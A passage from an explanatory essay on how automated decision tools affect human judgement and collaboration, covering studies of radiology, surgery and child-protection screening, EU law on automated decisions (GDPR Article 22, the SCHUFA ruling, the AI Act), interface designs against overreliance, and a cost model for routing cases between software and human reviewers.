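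Whether colleagues could see the AI conversation mattered more. Ratings were about 0.31 points higher when the worker used AI in a space that colleagues could see than when they used it privately. Half of the AI scenarios were of each kind, so ratings for visible use must have been about 0.15 points above the AI average. That would put them only about 0.09 points below the scenarios without AI, so most of the fall in ratings came from private use. One participant explained that colleagues could help "without me having to explain it from scratch". In Clark's terms, the visible conversation had already given them some common ground.

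Chow and colleagues measured intentions in imaginary situations, and people who say they would ask for help may not do so with a deadline approaching. The researchers recruited only people who used AI regularly and did not distrust it. Asking for help often leads to joint attention, but a colleague can answer a question without looking at the case.

In one company trial, however, employees worked and exchanged knowledge with more people after three months with an AI assistant. In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, Büchsenschuss and colleagues (2026) studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology-services firm. Randomly chosen teams got an assistant that drew on the firm's own information, and the rest worked as usual. According to HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, employees with the assistant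 gained an average of 7.8 collaborators, compared with 1.1 for the others, and 5.2 knowledge contacts, compared with 0.8.

It is less clear why this happened. An alternative abstract for the trial, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, suggests that the assistant acted as a "translator" that made collaboration easier, while the revised abstract suggests that it freed up time for collaboration. Both add that the assistant made employees more useful to consult, and technical staff did become more sought after than sales staff. According to HCL Review, the firm's leaders also strongly backed the assistant and provided extensive training, which may itself have led employees to talk to each other more.

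These results can both be right. Employees with the assistant also handled more projects, and a new project usually brings new contacts. Suppose an employee used to consult three colleagues on each of 10 projects and now consults an average of 2.5 on each of 14. Her consultations rise from 30 to 35 and her network grows, even though each project gets less discussion. So we can't tell from a count of contacts whether people attend to any single case together, which is what the critics care about.

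Science may offer an example of people attending to the same thing separately. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an analysis of 67.9 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published 67% more papers than those who did not, but papers that built on the same AI-based work cited one another 24% less often. More researchers may be building on the same result without drawing on each other's work. The study was not an experiment, though, and AI may instead attract researchers to topics where people work that way.

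*Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a trial that Georgetown and Oxford researchers scheduled for July 2026 to February 2027, should help show what people do rather than what they intend to do. It is designed to record how often workers with and without AI consult teammates and supervisors, and at what stage of the work.

### Radiologists and surgeons

Hospital doctors began talking to radiologists less when X-rays went digital, for reasons unrelated to trust in a machine. An X-ray used to be a single sheet of film, so a doctor who wanted to see it went to the radiology department, where the radiologist was. Once hospitals stored images digitally, doctors could open them on the ward. Bruce Reiner and colleagues reported in 1999 that the rate of in-person consultations with radiologists about ordinary X-rays fell by 82% after a veterans' hospital in Baltimore gave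 up film.

The new system only stored and displayed pictures, so nobody was deferring to its advice. The doctor and the radiologist still looked at the same image, but separately. This is the clearest measured case of a change from joint to parallel attention, though it only compares one hospital before and after the system was introduced. The figure does not show that diagnoses got worse, and doctors benefited from seeing images sooner. But the radiologist lost the chance to hear why the doctor was worried, which a written request may not explain.

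Robotic surgery shows that a shared view is not enough for learning. Matt Beane, who studies workplace technology, observed surgical training at American teaching hospitals and published the results in 2019. In a traditional operation, the surgeon usually needs a trainee's hands, so the two work on the same tissue for hours. A surgeon using a robot sits at a console and can control the instruments almost alone. Trainees could watch everything on a screen, often in better detail than before, but many got little practice and finished their training without becoming competent.

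The minority who did become competent used what Beane calls "shadow learning". They specialised in robotic work early, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and took on operations with little supervision. The robots were remote-controlled instruments, not AI, and fieldwork of this kind cannot establish how common the problem is. But when the surgeon depended on the trainee's hands, he had to keep track of what the trainee was seeing and doing, and at the console he no longer had to, even though they shared a screen.

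### Has anyone measured this in official decisions?

Researchers can measure joint attention more directly with eye-trackers. In 2013 Bertrand Schneider and Roy Pea had pairs of students study diagrams of the brain from separate rooms while eye-trackers recorded where they looked. Pairs who could see each other's gaze on the screen looked at the same place at the same time more often, and they learned more. Eye-tracking does not fully capture joint attention, since two people can look at the same spot by accident. This was less of a problem in Schneider and Pea's study because the students could see each other's gaze and were talking about the diagrams.

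Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement of official decisions about people with and without an automated decision system. The nearest evidence comes from child protection, and it is mixed. Staff at the Allegheny hotline recalled that they came to discuss scores critically less often, while workers' notes in the trial by Grimon and Mills suggest that having a score left teams more time for the allegation itself.

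A simple test would be to question colleagues separately after a case meeting. If the screener can say which fact worried her supervisor most, and he can say the same about her, they probably attended to the case together. Researchers could compare offices that show a score, offices that do not, and offices that show it only after the discussion. They would also need to ask whether the parents knew which facts the officials were considering and had a chance to dispute them.

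In some offices, working with AI would do little to reduce how much people attend to cases together, because they already work alone. Utah's bail judges already worked alone from files, so removing the score would not have led them to discuss cases with anyone.

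## Can human review or better design keep judgement in the decision?

European lawmakers have mostly responded to automated decisions by requiring a person to be involved. This keeps judgement in the decision only if that person has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree with the software.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Organisations may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person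 ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a gap. A bank could buy scores from another company, have an employee refuse everyone with a low one, and argue that a human had decided. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, closed part of this gap in its SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

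The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached its figure.

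This makes deference a legal question. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), it was not clear that a score could be a decision, and the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use it. The same score could therefore be a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it but only advice at a bank whose staff often reject it. This is sensible because the risk to the borrower depends on how people use the score. But a bank could try to avoid the rule by having its staff overturn a few scores for show.

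In 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, partly by making clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that human intervention might become a formality. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the changes. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the original Article 22 still applies.

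The EU's AI Act goes further, because it also covers systems that only advise. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, credit, welfare and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

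None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to support their learning. The delay was partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Developers therefore have no agreed way to show that people can oversee a system effectively.

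### Can reviewers do what the law asks?

Ben Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen found that people could not judge a risk score's accuracy, doubts that such duties can work. In a 2022 article he examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. He also thought the policies do harm by making it seem acceptable for a government to use a flawed algorithm as long as somebody is supposedly watching it.

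An online experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, published in 2024, supports both parts of Green's argument. The 292 participants could base a prediction on a recommendation from an algorithm or an equally accurate one from another person. They chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its recommendation. But the opportunity to adjust it made their final decisions less accurate. Participants were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate, a result that Lee and colleagues also cite as a reason to doubt human oversight.

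The participants were not trained overseers, though, and they had no private information about the cases. Allegheny's screeners did have such information, and they followed wrong scores somewhat less often than other scores. A minority of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study also improved on their tool. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule, but he is right that governments should not assume people can.

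A reviewer who cannot prevent mistakes may still take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened, can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the company behind it.

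In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she bore some responsibility. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention when they supervise automation.

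Difficult cases can also end up being no one's responsibility. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, distinguish the analysts who build a tool from the people who decide with it. Analysts have to set rules in advance for the general case, while decision-makers know the exceptions from experience. Each group may assume that the other will handle the exceptions. For example, a hotline's software developers might expect screeners to correct for old convictions, while the screeners assume the score already does.

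Green proposed that, before the public approves an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that their staff can oversee it effectively. That evidence would have to come from testing specific ways of overseeing it.

### Deciding first and slowing down

In the simplest design, people record their own judgement before they see the software's score. The score then cannot influence how a screener first reads the file, and the office can see whether she changed her mind afterwards. Over many cases, that record would show whether the changes helped, which final decisions alone cannot show.

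Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from AI. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but they found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it. So this design reduces deference to the AI but doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad.

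Other designs try to make people think when they get advice. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation.

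Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. These designs also mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least help. A short experiment doesn't give people time to get used to a delay. A nurse who meets the same 30-second delay fifty times a shift may use the time to do something else.

### Explanations and confidence figures

Explanations are supposed to help people notice when software bases its answer on a bad reason. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased predictions reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the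 clinicians also saw an explanation showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could be due to chance.

Explanations can even make people less critical. In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation can sound plausible when the recommendation is wrong.

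Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested in 2023 that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In their studies of 731 people, many of whom had to solve a maze, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much less work than solving the maze. Most official decisions are harder to check than a maze, but some parts are not. A Robodebt letter could have included the sentence "We assumed you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year." The woman who had lost her job halfway through would have seen the mistake at once, though the officer might not have. By contrast, a screener who learns that five earlier reports raised a family's score can check whether feuding parents made them, but not whether the model weighted them correctly.

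Software can also show a confidence level for each answer, so that people know which answers to check most carefully. The figure is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested the effect of showing confidence levels in 2020 by asking people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Seeing the AI's confidence level helped people rely on it more when it was more likely to be right, but this alone did not make their final predictions more accurate. A low-confidence warning is of little use to someone who knows nothing else that could settle the question.

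Software can easily display confidence figures, but people may then stop checking cases with high figures, including those where the file lacks important information.

### Practice and accountability

People need to keep practising without software if they are to step in when it fails. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, although some seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. This suggests that an office should have its staff practise whole decisions. For a screener, that includes questioning a caller as well as retyping old reports without the software.

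If the software helps, practising without it on real cases worsens results. The colonoscopy software at American veterans' facilities raised doctors' detection rate by 4 percentage points, so working without it one day in ten would lower their average rate by 0.4 points compared with using it every day. Simulated cases avoid this but take staff time. It is also unclear how much practice is enough, since the Polish doctors regularly worked without AI and their detection rate on those days still fell.

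Accountability might keep people attentive, depending on what they have to account for. In 2000 Skitka and her colleagues reported that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making them accountable for other parts of the task, such as tracking the moving target, did not have this effect. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they must explain their decision process to an audience whose opinion they do not know, and that people who know an audience's opinion tend to say what it wants to hear.

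That helps explain why accountability seems to have increased deference in Allegheny. Staff there had to give reasons only when they rejected the default, so they knew which decision their managers expected. An office could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where the screener and the software agreed.

This would take time, and it might penalise tacit knowledge. To reduce that risk, the office could accept "the caller went quiet when I asked about the cousin" as a reason, then check over several years how often such reasons turn out to be good.

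### Which cases should go to a person?

These designs mostly assume that a person looks at every case. Another option is to let software handle some cases and have people concentrate on the rest. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, led by Kristina Lång, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram, though at least one always did. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram, but in the trial only one read most of those that the AI rated as low-risk. The team reported in 2025 that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images, so we cannot say how much of the benefit came from allocating their time better.

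An organisation should send a case to a person when the expected cost of the machine's error exceeds the expected cost of the person's error plus the cost of review. Let $m$ be the chance that the machine is wrong about the case, $h$ the chance that the person is, $L$ the cost of a wrong decision and $r$ the cost of the review. The case should go to a person if

$$mL > hL + r, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad m > h + \frac{r}{L}.$$

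Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 claims. A wrong decision costs $2,000, and a human reviewer costs $60 per claim and is wrong 10% of the time. The threshold is $0.10 + 60/2{,}000 = 0.13$, so a person should decide any claim on which the software has more than a 13% chance of being wrong. The software gets 3% of the 900 straightforward claims wrong and 30% of the 100 complicated ones. A straightforward claim has an expected cost of $60 if the software decides it and $260 if a person does. A complicated claim has an expected cost of $600 if the software decides it and $260 if a person does.

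| Who decides | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Software decides all 1,000 claims | $114,000 |
| A person decides all 1,000 claims | $260,000 |
| Software decides 900, a person decides the 100 complicated ones | $80,000 |
| The same division, after reviewers' error rate rises to 30% | $120,000 |

As the last row shows, the benefit depends on the reviewers' skill. If their error rate rises to 30% because they get less practice or never learned the work properly, sending them the complicated claims is worse than leaving everything to the software. An office that still used the old figure of 10% would not notice the problem. If it updated the figure, under the rule it would send reviewers no cases, and they would get no practice. The office also has to measure $h$ on the complicated claims, because someone who makes few mistakes on ordinary claims may make many on these.

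The rule also fails if the software cannot recognise an unusual case. Suppose that 24 of the 27 errors in the 900 straightforward claims occur among 30 claims whose files lack an important fact, such as the date a job ended. The software cannot distinguish these 30 from the other 870, so it gives every claim a 3% chance of error, which is correct on average and well below the threshold. If the office could find the 30 and have a person decide them with the usual 10% error rate, it would save another $40,200, half of the remaining cost.

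Checking a random sample would reveal the problem but not solve it. Reviewing 45 of the straightforward claims would cost $2,700 and find, on average, 1.5 of the 30. Claimants, however, often know what their files leave out.

### Letting the machine decide, with an appeal

Some scholars would therefore fully automate many decisions and let people appeal to a human. Routine review makes a good system worse if reviewers mostly reverse correct decisions, and reviewing all 900 straightforward claims would cost the office $54,000. Agarwal and colleagues likewise thought it usually better to give each X-ray to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to both.

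The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that people have a better claim to a well-calibrated machine decision than to a human one. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2023) thinks automation could serve the traditional aims of American administrative law, because software does not take bribes or pursue its own interests. He compares an algorithm with a thermometer. An official who fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Coglianese still worries that automated government would lack empathy, and wants people to be able to speak to a human being and have their difficulties acknowledged.

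The thermometer comparison works best when everyone agrees on what the software should measure, as they do that a thermometer should measure temperature. The health software predicted cost accurately, but cost was the wrong thing to measure. Appeals would not have revealed this, because patients could not challenge a score they had never heard of.

Appeals also depend on people noticing an error and being able to challenge it. Most people in the Robodebt pilots never made contact, and tribunals set aside individual debts without stopping the scheme. A child cannot appeal against a hotline's decision not to send an investigator, and someone who is overpaid has little reason to complain. Full automation is therefore most suitable where the relevant facts are on file, the person harmed can recognise a mistake, and the agency can undo it before it does much damage. An agency could, for instance,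 be barred from collecting a disputed debt until somebody has heard the appeal.

It would also need competent people to hear appeals. Officials have usually learned to judge claims by deciding ordinary ones, and under full automation they would have no ordinary claims to decide.
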